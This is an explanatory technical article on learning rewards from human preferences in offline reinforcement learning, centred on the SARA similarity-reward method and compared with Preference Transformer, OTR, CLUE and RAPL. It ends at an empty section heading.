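# Reward as similarity to preferred behaviour in offline reinforcement learning

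## Learning from recorded behaviour and human preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical score called the reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down a good reward, so researchers have people compare examples of behaviour, and an algorithm works out a reward from their choices. Similarity rewards are a variant in which behaviour earns more reward the more closely it resembles the examples people preferred. The clearest example is *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA), a method from Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025).

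In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s_t$, which for a simulated robot is a list of joint angles and velocities. It picks an action $a_t$, such as the torques to apply at the joints. The environment then returns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and moves to the next state. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, written $\pi$. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, and a good policy has a high expected return. In training, most algorithms maximise a discounted sum, $\sum_k \gamma^k r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$, where a factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for slightly less. Because the return covers the whole episode, a good policy sometimes selects an action with a low immediate reward that leads to higher rewards later.

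Supplying the reward is often the hard part. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of stable walking, where a designer must combine speed, energy use and an upright torso into one number. On real machines, the designer may also need motion trackers or accelerometers to measure these quantities.

### Offline learning and IQL

Ordinary reinforcement learning gathers its data by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, with no new interaction during training. This suits robots, for which millions of exploratory attempts would be expensive and sometimes dangerous.

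To improve on the recorded behaviour, an algorithm has to estimate how well other actions would turn out, and for actions that are rare or absent in the data, those estimates are little better than guesses. An algorithm that always picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick actions it has overestimated, and it cannot run new trials to correct the error. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a standard measure of how poorly the data covers the target policy, the largest ratio between how often that policy would visit a given state and action and how often the recorded behaviour did. Their error bound grows with the square root of this ratio. If the ratio quadruples, the bound doubles, and it takes four times as many recorded trajectories to bring it back down.

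A policy therefore has to stay near its data. Some algorithms penalise the policy directly for leaving the recorded actions, and some bias the value estimates to discourage unrecorded actions. Others never estimate the value of unrecorded actions.

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), takes this last course. Recorded steps and their rewards go in, and a policy comes out. Training fits two functions. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and its target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $r + \gamma V(s')$. $V(s)$ estimates the value of the state itself, and it is fitted to $Q$ at the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

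$$\ell_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, a common setting, the loss weights underestimates by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3. Suppose half the recorded actions in some state have a $Q$ of 0 and the other half a $Q$ of 10. An ordinary squared error would put $V$ at 5, while the asymmetric loss puts it at 7. $V$ thus leans towards the better recorded actions without requiring $Q$ estimates for unrecorded ones. The last step is weighted imitation, in which the policy copies the recorded actions, each with weight $\exp(\beta(Q - V))$, so that actions better than $V$ count for more. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) explains that the constant $\beta$ sets where the result falls between copying the recorded behaviour and acting greedily on the estimates.

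IQL works the same way whatever the source of its rewards, so researchers can swap in a learned reward without changing anything else. But the scale of the rewards does matter. In the IQL case study in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), leaving out reward normalisation cut the total return by 17.2%. Kim and colleagues therefore rescale their learned rewards before running IQL, using the gap between the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, and Rajaram and colleagues do the same.

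### Preference labels and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference label records a judgement on two trajectory segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, each a short run of consecutive states and actions. The label $y$ is 0 if the first is better, 1 if the second is better and 0.5 if they are equal. These relative judgements are much easier to give than scores. But IQL needs a reward at every step, and a label covers a whole segment, typically 100 steps, without showing which steps made that segment better or worse.

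The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and was devised for ranking by paired comparison. It assumes that each step has some hidden reward $\hat r$, and that the chance of preferring a segment depends on its summed reward:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t)\right)}.$$

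If the second segment's rewards sum to 3 and the first's to 1, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the second is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or 0.88. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. A neural network computes $\hat r$, and training adjusts it to make the observed labels probable by minimising the cross-entropy between prediction and label. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the labeller chose the second segment and 2.13 if the labeller chose the first. If the label is "equal", training moves the two sums closer together.

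*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline built on this model as two phases. The first fits the reward model to a small set of labelled pairs. The second uses the fitted model to assign a reward to every step of a much larger unlabelled dataset, then runs an offline algorithm such as IQL on the result. The policy therefore learns about human preferences only through these inferred rewards.

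The assumption that preferences depend on the sum of rewards is the model's weak point, and Gao and colleagues use a small gamble to show how it can fail. A risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always yields zero and is better on average. Lucky gambles are over-represented in their four labelled comparisons. The fitted model credits both the gamble and the good state for each win, and so assigns a higher reward to gambling than to playing safe. Kim and colleagues also object on psychological grounds. People who watch a clip give extra weight to striking moments, and earlier events affect how they interpret later ones, whereas the basic model weights all steps equally and scores each in isolation.

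Scoring whole trajectories instead of single steps also increases statistical error, even when the model is correct. Ren and Xie prove that with one outcome score per trajectory, the best possible offline method has an error that grows with the square of the trajectory's length, one power more than when every step has its own reward. Their guarantee for learning from pairwise preferences has the same leading dependence on length. These results suggest that preferences can support offline learning, but that learning is hard when trajectories are long and labels are few.

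### The tasks and their labels

Most of the experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour from simulated control tasks, four of which are relevant here. Hopper has a one-legged robot and walker2d a two-legged one, and both should move forward without falling. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm must open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and slide open a cabinet, in that order. In Adroit pen, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom must handle a pen.

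| Task | Numbers per action | Datasets and labelled pairs | What the labellers were to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | medium-replay 500, medium-expert 100 | Distance to the right at low energy cost; an unsteady landing outweighs extra distance |
| Walker2d | 6 | medium-replay 500, medium-expert 100 | The same, with near-falls, slipping and walking on one leg counting against a segment |
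| Franka Kitchen | 9 | partial 100, mixed 100 | More of the four goals completed in order; then fewer irrelevant tasks; then work under way on another goal |
| Adroit pen | 24 | human 100, cloned 100 | No printed instructions |

The dataset names describe the source of the recordings. A medium-replay set contains all the experience a partly trained policy has accumulated, including its early failures. A medium-expert set mixes equal amounts of expert and partly trained behaviour. The kitchen and pen data come from human demonstrations.

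Kim and colleagues supplied the preference labels for hopper, walker2d and pen. The kitchen labels come from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), which followed the same protocol. A labeller watches two three-second clips of 100 steps each and picks the one that better serves the task, or declares a tie. Kim and colleagues labelled the locomotion tasks themselves because they expected crowd workers to produce noisier labels. The original datasets are therefore about as clean as human labels get. The reported labelling time of ten minutes or less for the 500-pair sets seems too short, since 500 three-second comparisons take 25 minutes to watch at normal speed, even with both clips side by side.

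A script can also produce labels by adding up the environment reward (the reward written into the simulator) over each segment and choosing the segment with the larger sum. For hopper and walker2d, that reward combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying up, which is close but not identical to what the human labellers were looking for. Kim and colleagues found that human and scripted labels differed fairly often on every task they checked, partly because the script missed events such as a robot starting to fall.

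In the offline experiments the environment reward stays hidden during training and serves afterwards as the yardstick. Researchers run the finished policy in the simulator, measure its average return $R$ and report

$$100 \cdot \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one. Scores above 100 are possible. AntMaze, a popular D4RL maze task, is missing from the later comparisons because An and colleagues found a bug in it: the recordings assume a goal that changes from episode to episode, while the simulator keeps the goal fixed.

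### The methods for comparison

Three existing methods serve as baselines for SARA. Preference Transformer (PT), from Kim and colleagues, keeps the two-stage pipeline but replaces the simple reward model with a transformer, a network for sequences, so that each step's reward can depend on earlier steps and some steps can count more than others. PT with adaptive denoising (PT+ADT) adds a filter from Rajaram and colleagues. At each training step, the filter discards the pairs with the largest loss, up to 30% of them, because their labels may be wrong. Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), from An and colleagues, has no reward model. It trains a network to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then trains the policy to match the actions in the preferred segment more closely than those in the other.

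PT is a serious competitor. Kim and colleagues report that IQL trained on PT's rewards scored an average of 83.7 across four hopper and walker2d datasets with human labels, compared with 84.4 using the true environment reward and 62.4 using the plain step-by-step reward model. On these tasks, a few hundred comparisons could replace a hand-written reward with little loss in score, provided the model trained on them was flexible enough and the labels were good.

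Similarity rewards use the same labels differently. Segments that won their comparisons form one set, segments that lost form another, and the pairings are discarded. The method then learns a description of what the winners share and the losers lack, and rewards new behaviour at each step according to how closely it resembles that description. In SARA, the description is a single vector that a neural network computes from the whole set of winners. The sets can differ in size and need not come from pairs; a person could instead pick good examples from a collection of recordings. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this training does not tie the sum of a segment's rewards to anyone's judgement of that segment, so high resemblance may or may not go with progress on the task.

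## Turning similarity into a reward for every step

IQL needs a reward for every recorded step, but SARA's description of good behaviour is a single vector for the whole set of preferred segments. The network that computes this vector is an encoder, which turns a segment or a set of segments into a vector called a latent. Rajaram and colleagues train the encoder by contrastive learning, which places the latents of groups of preferred segments close together and far from those of groups of non-preferred ones. They then freeze its weights. Passing the full preferred set through the frozen encoder gives the preferred latent, $z_p^*$, a fixed vector of 16 numbers. The same encoder then helps to compute the reward for each step.

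At step $t$ of a recorded trajectory, the encoder takes in all states and actions from the start of the trajectory up to and including that step, and turns them into a latent $z_t$. The reward is the cosine of the angle between this latent and the preferred one:

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*) = \frac{z_t \cdot z_p^*}{\|z_t\|\,\|z_p^*\|}.$$

The reward is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A latent 60 degrees away from $z_p^*$ gets a reward of 0.5. Computing this reward for every step of every trajectory labels the whole dataset, and IQL then runs on it as usual.

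A more general form also uses the non-preferred latent $z_n^*$, which the encoder computes from the full set of non-preferred segments:

$$r_t = \cos(z_t, z_p^*) - \alpha \cos(z_t, z_n^*).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much resemblance to the non-preferred set lowers a step's reward. By default, $\alpha = 0$, so the reward depends only on resemblance to the preferred set.

The rewards then go through the same rescaling as Preference Transformer's. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant changes IQL's result because it also multiplies the gap $Q - V$, which sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. The policy with the highest return stays the same.

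### Differences between training and labelling

The encoder trains on segments of 100 steps, but when it labels a dataset its input grows one step at a time. Its output at step 5, based on only five steps, has to be comparable with its output at step 100. Rajaram and colleagues partly tested whether this difference in length matters by training on random segments of 10, 20 and so on up to 100 steps. The final policies scored about the same, with slightly less variation between runs on hopper medium-replay. They also tried preventing the encoder from using later steps to interpret earlier ones, which made no difference or slightly hurt the policy. These results suggest that short inputs are not a serious problem, although neither test covers the first nine steps of an episode.

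Long inputs may be a bigger concern. Hopper and walker2d episodes can last 1,000 steps, and the paper mentions no limit on how much of the trajectory the encoder receives. If the implementation has no limit, 900 of the 1,000 rewards in a full episode come from inputs longer than any in training.

The encoder also averages over time steps, so each new step makes up a smaller share of its input, about a tenth at step 10 and a hundredth at step 100. These shares are only a rough guide because a transformer layer before the averaging lets the steps influence one another. Still, the reward probably reacts quickly to early actions and slowly to late ones. A hopper that moves well for 99 steps and then stumbles is likely to keep most of its reward for a while. IQL can still learn that the stumble was a mistake, since $Q$ includes later rewards, but the signal will be weaker and later than one from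 a reward that depends only on the current step.

The encoder also processes sets of different sizes in training and labelling. In training, it compares groups of segments, and the preferred latent for hopper medium-replay summarises about 690 segments because tied pairs contribute both of theirs. When the encoder labels a trajectory, the set contains only that trajectory.

Groups of segments are much easier to tell apart than single segments. Suppose some feature averages 0.2 among preferred segments and −0.2 among non-preferred ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Using the sign of this feature would classify single segments correctly 58% of the time, but using the sign of its average would classify groups of 100 correctly 98% of the time. An encoder could therefore do very well on its training task while giving unreliable scores to single trajectories.

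The evidence is more reassuring than this example, at least on hopper medium-replay. Rajaram and colleagues plotted the latents of individual segments, and most of the preferred and non-preferred ones fell into separate clusters. But the encoder had trained on these same segments, so the plot doesn't show how well the encoder separates new ones.

### A reward that depends on history

IQL's $Q(s,a)$ takes only the current state and action, whereas SARA's reward depends on everything that came before. Imagine two recorded hoppers in the same posture taking the same action, one after a long steady run and the other after a shaky start. SARA gives them different rewards. IQL has a single $Q$ for both cases, so it fits the average:

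$$\bar r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the histories in the dataset. In continuous tasks the exact same state almost never recurs, but the network averages over similar ones in much the same way.

An action can therefore get credit for the trajectories it tends to appear in. If most of the recorded examples of a slightly clumsy action come from a skilled policy, the good steps before it will raise its average reward. The average also reflects the routes the recorded policies took to each state, and the new policy will reach the same states by other routes. SARA might reward those routes quite differently, but IQL never computes those rewards.

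Preference Transformer (PT) has the same problem, since its rewards also depend on earlier steps. History dependence is therefore not a disadvantage of SARA relative to PT, but it does complicate any claim that IQL optimises what SARA measures.

### Replacing comparisons with classification

Rajaram and colleagues use a result about language models to justify scoring behaviour one item at a time. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) asked whether learning a reward from preferences requires the Bradley-Terry model. In their setting, a language model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model gives the whole response one score. Because the score only has to identify the better response, a learned reward only needs to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, as any increasing function of the true reward would.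 Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency.

The Bradley-Terry model has this property, but Sun and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier, which is much simpler, can have it too. The classifier takes each response separately and predicts whether the labeller chose or rejected it. Like SARA, it doesn't use the information about which responses were paired.

This works if opponents come at random from the same pool, because better responses then win more often, even though a mediocre response can beat a bad one. Suppose half the opponents have a reward of 0 and half a reward of 2, and the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model. A response with a reward of 1 wins 50% of its comparisons, and one with a reward of 3 wins 84%. A classifier that correctly estimates the chance of being chosen will therefore rank the responses by their true reward. The argument fails if good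 responses mostly face good opponents, because their win rates then understate their quality.

The pairings also provide less information here than in a typical ranking problem. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot arena, where over 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models and each model was compared with many others. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in one comparison, so any method has to generalise from the responses' features. The preference sets for hopper and walker2d are similarly sparse.

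Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments across six base language models, two datasets and six levels of labelling noise. According to Rajaram and colleagues' summary, the classifier outperformed Bradley-Terry models once more than 10% of the labels were wrong. This is encouraging for SARA, but the task was to score complete responses to prompts.

### From whole responses to single steps

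Getting the order right is harder in control tasks because the algorithm adds up rewards over many steps. For example, if two three-step runs have true rewards of 0, 0, 9 and 4, 4, 4, the second is better, with a total of 12 against 9. Squaring every reward keeps the individual steps in order but changes the totals to 81 and 48, so the first run wins. A reward that ranks every step correctly can therefore still lead to the wrong policy. Adding a positive constant to every step's reward can also change the best policy when episodes vary in length, because it makes surviving longer worth more.

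SARA departs further from the original result. The labels record which 100-step segments people preferred, so the classification argument can at most provide a correct ranking of such segments. But SARA scores every partial trajectory, and IQL adds up the scores. The argument doesn't show that these sums rank trajectories correctly. Rajaram and colleagues present their derivation as motivation and say that a full theoretical treatment is still needed.

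In an experiment closer to SARA's setting, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Reward Labeling*, give every step of a chosen segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected one −1. They prove that these labels fit the preferences as well as any rewards between −1 and 1 can, provided no state-action pair appears twice. A preference model fits a preference better the further the chosen segment's total reward exceeds the rejected one's, and this gap is largest when every chosen step gets +1 and every rejected step gets −1. A reward model trained on pairs would approach the same rewards if it were flexible enough to treat every step separately.

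Xu and colleagues tested this on nine D4RL locomotion datasets with 20-step segments and simulated labels, training the policy on the labelled segments themselves. With their binary rewards, the policy scored 65.2 on average, compared with 56.2 with a standard reward model and 85.0 with the true rewards. The binary rewards beat the reward model on seven of the nine datasets, but on hopper medium-replay the policy scored only 28.5 with them, compared with 94.1 with the true rewards.

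So labelling steps by whether their segment was preferred can work better than fitting a reward model to the pairs, even in control tasks. But the hopper result shows that it can also perform much worse. SARA may do better than fixed labels because its rewards vary within a segment and extend to unlabelled trajectories. Both advantages depend on the encoder.

### The probability formula

To connect SARA to the classification argument, Rajaram and colleagues estimate the probability that a trajectory belongs with the preferred ones. They give the preferred and non-preferred latents a weight each, equal to the exponential of their cosine similarity to $z_t$, and take the preferred share:

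$$P(\text{preferred} \mid z_t) = \frac{e^{\cos(z_t, z_p^*)}}{e^{\cos(z_t, z_p^*)} + e^{\cos(z_t, z_n^*)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{\cos(z_t, z_p^*)}$ gives

$$P(\text{preferred} \mid z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \cos(z_t, z_p^*) - \cos(z_t, z_n^*).$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, but its input compares one trajectory with two fixed reference points. The form was chosen because the training loss also uses exponentials of cosine similarities.

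The formula can only give probabilities between about 0.12 and 0.88. Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $d$ lies between −2 and 2, and the probability lies between $1/(1+e^2)$ and $1/(1+e^{-2})$. Even a trajectory that matches the preferred latent perfectly and points directly away from the non-preferred one has an estimated 12% chance of not being preferred. Reaching these limits requires the two reference latents to point in exactly opposite directions. If they are at right angles, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.80.

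The training loss avoids this limit by dividing the cosines by a constant called the temperature, which SARA sets to 0.1. Dividing by it in the formula too would multiply $d$ by 10, so the probability could range from almost 0 to almost 1. Without a temperature, the formula is therefore not a calibrated estimate of how often people would prefer a trajectory.

This does little harm if only the order matters, because the probability rises whenever $d$ does. Dropping the second cosine from $d$ matters more, because it can change the order.

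### Leaving out the non-preferred latent

A two-dimensional example shows what the second term contributes. The preferred latent is at 0 degrees and the non-preferred latent is at 90 degrees. A trajectory at 45 degrees is equally close to both, while one at −45 degrees is just as close to the preferred latent but much further from the non-preferred one. SARA's default reward is 0.71 for both trajectories, whereas the probability formula gives 0.50 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Without the second term, a trajectory can become more similar to the non-preferred segments and keep the same reward, as long as its angle to the preferred latent stays the same.

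The second term seems to add little in practice. Rajaram and colleagues report that a weight of zero worked best in all their experiments, offline and online.

The geometry of contrastive learning may explain this. The loss falls as latents of the same kind become more alike and latents of different kinds become less alike. With only two kinds, both happen as fully as possible when all the preferred latents are at one point and all the non-preferred latents are at the opposite point. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) shows that, for any number of classes up to a limit set by the dimension, each class collapses to a single point at the minimum of the loss, and the points form a regular simplex. This is a pair of opposite points for two classes and an equilateral triangle for three. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025)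 proves the same kind of collapse for a closely related loss.

If the two reference latents are opposites, then $z_n^* = -z_p^*$ and $\cos(z_t, z_n^*) = -\cos(z_t, z_p^*)$. The general reward becomes

$$r_t = (1 + \alpha)\cos(z_t, z_p^*).$$

Changing $\alpha$ now changes only the scale of the reward. The probability formula also becomes an increasing function of the default reward alone, so dropping the second term loses nothing.

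In this ideal case, SARA's score is also closely related to an ordinary classifier's. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* shows that once the latents reach the simplex arrangement, the best linear classifier's weights point along the class positions. For two opposite classes, this classifier's score is a positive multiple of $\cos(z_t, z_p^*)$. SARA would then have learned a classifier without explicitly training one, and would be close to the method of Sun and colleagues.

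The success of a zero weight does not prove this interpretation. The non-preferred segments may instead fail in too many different ways for a single vector to describe them usefully. The theory also describes a perfect minimum, and SARA applies its loss to groups of segments, so single trajectories can end up elsewhere. In the plot of individual hopper latents, some segments lie close to neither reference latent. Measuring the cosine between $z_p^*$ and $z_n^*$ would test the interpretation directly, because the value should be close to −1 if the interpretation is right.

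Complete collapse would be bad for SARA. Every preferred segment would earn 1 and every non-preferred segment −1, so a good segment would earn the same reward as an excellent one. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training settings that avoid collapse by preserving some variation within each class. SARA seems to need an encoder that separates the two groups well but keeps the differences within each group.

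### Transferring preferences from hopper to walker2d

SARA produces an explicit reward, so its users can apply preferences from one dataset to another. DPPO cannot easily do this because it trains a policy directly and never assigns rewards to steps.

Rajaram and colleagues tried to use human preferences about the one-legged hopper to train the two-legged walker2d. The robots have different numbers of joints, so a hopper state has 11 numbers and a walker state has 17. They first converted the hopper data to the walker's format by copying the joint angles, velocities and torques of the hopper's leg to both of the walker's legs. The torso's height, tilt and velocities stayed the same.

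They trained the encoder on the converted hopper preferences and used it to label the walker2d medium-replay dataset, without any preferences about walkers. IQL then trained a policy on those rewards. Across eight random seeds, the policy scored a few points below one trained with SARA's rewards from real walker preferences. Both policies' scores varied less between runs and episodes than those of policies trained on the environment reward.

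This result is surprising because the conversion is physically unrealistic, as Rajaram and colleagues acknowledge. A good walker alternates its legs, while both legs of the converted hopper always move together. The encoder's training data contains no examples of an ordinary walking gait. A plausible explanation is that the encoder relies on features the two robots share, such as forward speed and an upright torso, which matter in both sets of labelling instructions.

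Another possible explanation is that IQL can learn to walk from this dataset even with a fairly crude reward. Comparing the transferred reward with rewards from an untrained encoder, or with a constant reward, would help separate the two explanations. Without such a comparison, the experiment shows that the transferred reward was good enough for this dataset, but not how much of the hopper preference it preserved.

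### Adding a preference to a known task reward

Designers can sometimes specify the goal but not the preferred way of reaching it. For example, a robot may have a good reward for touching an object and still move in jerks that damage its joints. Users can supply the missing preference by adding SARA's reward to the task reward at each step.

Rajaram and colleagues tested this with Reacher, a simulated arm that must move to a target. They imagined a labeller who always wants the arm to turn counterclockwise, perhaps because something blocks the other route. The preferred set contained only counterclockwise movements towards a large, easy target. The non-preferred set came from a policy that was trained on the task reward alone and turned whichever way was shorter. No one compared pairs of movements, and the encoder received no explicit information about direction or target location.

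The two sets overlapped heavily. For targets in the upper half of the space, the shortest route was often counterclockwise, so many movements in the non-preferred set were what the labeller wanted. The encoder still learned to assign lower similarity where the two styles differed.

The final test used a small target placed so that the shortest path to it was clockwise. This time the agent learned online, by interacting with the simulator, using Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient. It took the clockwise path when trained on the task reward alone. Adding the similarity reward made it go counterclockwise, even though it received a lower task reward for doing so.

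Only the non-preferred set had examples of this target. The preferred direction still generalised to it, at least when the task reward also encouraged the arm to move towards it. The encoder could have learned to associate that part of the space with bad behaviour, which would have discouraged the arm from going there at all.

Rajaram and colleagues describe this as a toy experiment, and the preference was unusually simple. The result also depends on the relative size of the two rewards. If the similarity reward is too small, the agent will ignore the preferred style, and if it is too large, the agent may move in the preferred style without reaching the target. Adding the two rewards one-to-one worked for Reacher, but other tasks may need a different balance.

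## Rewards from closeness to demonstrations

SARA builds its target from segments preferred in comparisons. Several earlier methods instead use demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done well, and often need only one. They reward new behaviour for being close to the demonstration, with some comparing raw states and others comparing latents. Some match each new state to particular moments of the demonstration, while others reduce the whole demonstration to a single point, as SARA does with its preferred segments.

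### Matching trajectories by optimal transport

*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Optimal Transport Reward labeling (OTR), which takes one or more demonstrations and a large dataset without rewards. OTR compares raw state vectors without an encoder and ignores actions. It uses the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

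Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. OTR gives each of the $T$ states in a recorded trajectory a mass of $1/T$ and each of the $T'$ states in the demonstration a capacity of $1/T'$. It then looks for the transport plan $\mu^*$ that moves all the mass at the lowest total cost, where the cost $c$ of a move is the distance between the two states. The reward for a state is minus its share of the bill:

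$$r(s_t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T'} c(s_t, s^e_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

Suppose the trajectory has two states, A1 and A2, and the demonstration has two, E1 and E2, with these distances:

| | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each state has a mass or capacity of 0.5. Sending A1 to E1 and A2 to E2 has a transport cost of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. Sending A1 to E2 and A2 to E1 has a cost of 0.25. Any mixture of the two plans has a cost in between, so the second plan is optimal. The rewards are −0.15 for A1 and −0.10 for A2.

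A1 gets a lower reward than A2 even though it is closer to the demonstration. E1 can be matched with only one of them, and matching A2 with another state would increase the total distance more than moving A1 does. The plan also pairs the trajectory's first state with the demonstration's last, because the calculation ignores the order of states. A trajectory that visited the demonstration's states in reverse would therefore earn a perfect score.

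When there are several demonstrations, OTR computes a set of rewards for each and keeps the set with the highest total. It then applies an exponential function that makes the negative rewards positive, and trains IQL on the result. Luo and colleagues do this to keep the rewards in a suitable range, but positive rewards also favour staying upright on hopper and walker2d, where a fall ends the episode. This may account for some of OTR's success on these tasks.

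Luo and colleagues tested OTR on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, covering hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah, a two-legged runner. IQL trained on OTR's rewards scored 76.2 on average with one demonstration and 77.1 with ten, compared with 76.9 using the true reward. Imitating the whole dataset scored 51.9, while imitating the best tenth of the trajectories scored 74.0.

That last figure suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing which trajectories are good. OTR had some of this knowledge too, since Luo and colleagues used the episode with the highest true return in each dataset as the demonstration. They did not use the environment reward for anything else in training, but someone without an environment reward would have to supply a good demonstration themselves.

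### Distance to a single expert embedding

*CLUE* (Calibrated Latent Guidance; Liu, Zu and colleagues, 2023) is closer to SARA because it rewards nearness to one fixed point in a learned latent space. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder on single state-action pairs from both the demonstrations and the unlabelled data. The encoder maps each pair to a Gaussian over latents, with mean $\mu(s,a)$ and spread $\sigma(s,a)$. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the action from the state and a latent $z$ sampled from that Gaussian. Training also penalises Gaussians that differ from a standard normal distribution.

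The expert embedding $z_e$ is the average latent over all the demonstration pairs. The reward falls with squared distance from it:

$$r(s,a) = \exp\left(-c\,\|z_e - z(s,a)\|^2\right).$$

A pair at the expert embedding has a reward of 1. If the constant $c$ is 1, the reward is 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2.

This doesn't work well with an ordinary autoencoder, which learns to reproduce actions and has no reason to group the expert's together. In an AntMaze dataset, Liu and colleagues found expert and non-expert latents mixed up with each other, so their average was a poor description of expert behaviour. They therefore add a calibration loss, which applies only to the demonstration data $\mathcal{D}^e$:

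$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{calibr}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}^e}\left[\|\mu(s,a)\|^2 + \|\sigma(s,a)\|^2\right].$$

This pulls every expert latent towards the origin and shrinks its spread, so $z_e$ is close to zero. The reward then mostly measures how far a pair lies from the origin. Unlabelled pairs should remain spread out, because nothing counteracts the penalty that keeps them near a standard normal distribution. In $d$ dimensions, samples from that distribution have an average squared distance of $d$ from the origin.

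CLUE's calibration loss deliberately causes a kind of collapse, so that all expert steps are treated as equal. This does little harm because a demonstrator is supposed to be good throughout, and performance generally fell when Liu and colleagues removed the loss. The same kind of collapse would be a problem for SARA because preferred segments vary much more in quality.

With one demonstration, CLUE averaged 79.4 on the nine locomotion datasets, above the 76.9 for the true reward and the 76.2 that Liu and colleagues list for OTR. The comparison with OTR is probably uneven because CLUE's demonstrations came from a separate expert policy trained online with the true reward, while OTR's were most likely the best episode in each dataset. Luo and colleagues used those episodes in the original OTR runs, and their scores match the listed ones on every dataset, down to the standard deviations.

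On AntMaze and the Adroit hand tasks, CLUE also took its demonstrations from the datasets. It averaged 69.3 to OTR's 66.0 on AntMaze, and 19.2 to OTR's 15.3 on Adroit. Nearly all of the Adroit lead came from the two pen datasets, where the standard deviations were about 20 points. The evidence that CLUE's latent space works better than the raw states OTR uses is therefore fairly weak.

### Using preferences to define closeness

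The choice of representation matters more for camera images, because two frames can look almost identical but differ in the one detail a person cares about. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which uses preferences to learn which differences matter and then applies an optimal-transport reward.

A labeller ranks videos in groups of three. An image network turns each frame into 32 numbers, and the distance $d$ between two videos is the optimal-transport cost between their embedded frames. With video $i$ as the reference point, the model's probability that $j$ is more similar to it than $k$ is

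$$P = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)} + e^{-d(i,k)}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distances in place of summed rewards. Training adjusts the network's last layer to make the labeller's rankings more likely. RAPL then freezes the network and computes each new frame's reward with OTR's formula, matching embedded frames to those of a preferred demonstration.

Tian and colleagues tested this in simulation, with agents that learned online. In one task, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A policy trained with RAPL, which used 150 ranked triplets, succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as a policy trained on the true reward. They also ran the same optimal-transport reward with five other image representations, including one from a network trained to classify everyday photographs. None of the resulting policies succeeded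 much more than 10% of the time. Since only the representation changed, this is good evidence that an encoder can learn from preferences which features to compare.

RAPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model is harder to interpret, because RAPL also had ten expert demonstrations to match against and the reward model had none. A model trained to predict rewards directly from the same 150 triplets also stayed near 10%. It improved with 300 triplets but still did worse than RAPL. Tian and colleagues describe direct reward prediction as competitive in a simpler two-dimensional environment.

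RAPL needed few labels, and still succeeded about 45% of the time with only 25 triplets. But the labeller was a program that ranked videos by the true reward, so these results don't show how well the method works when human labellers make mistakes. Tian and colleagues list robustness to noisy feedback as future work.

### Which ingredients matter

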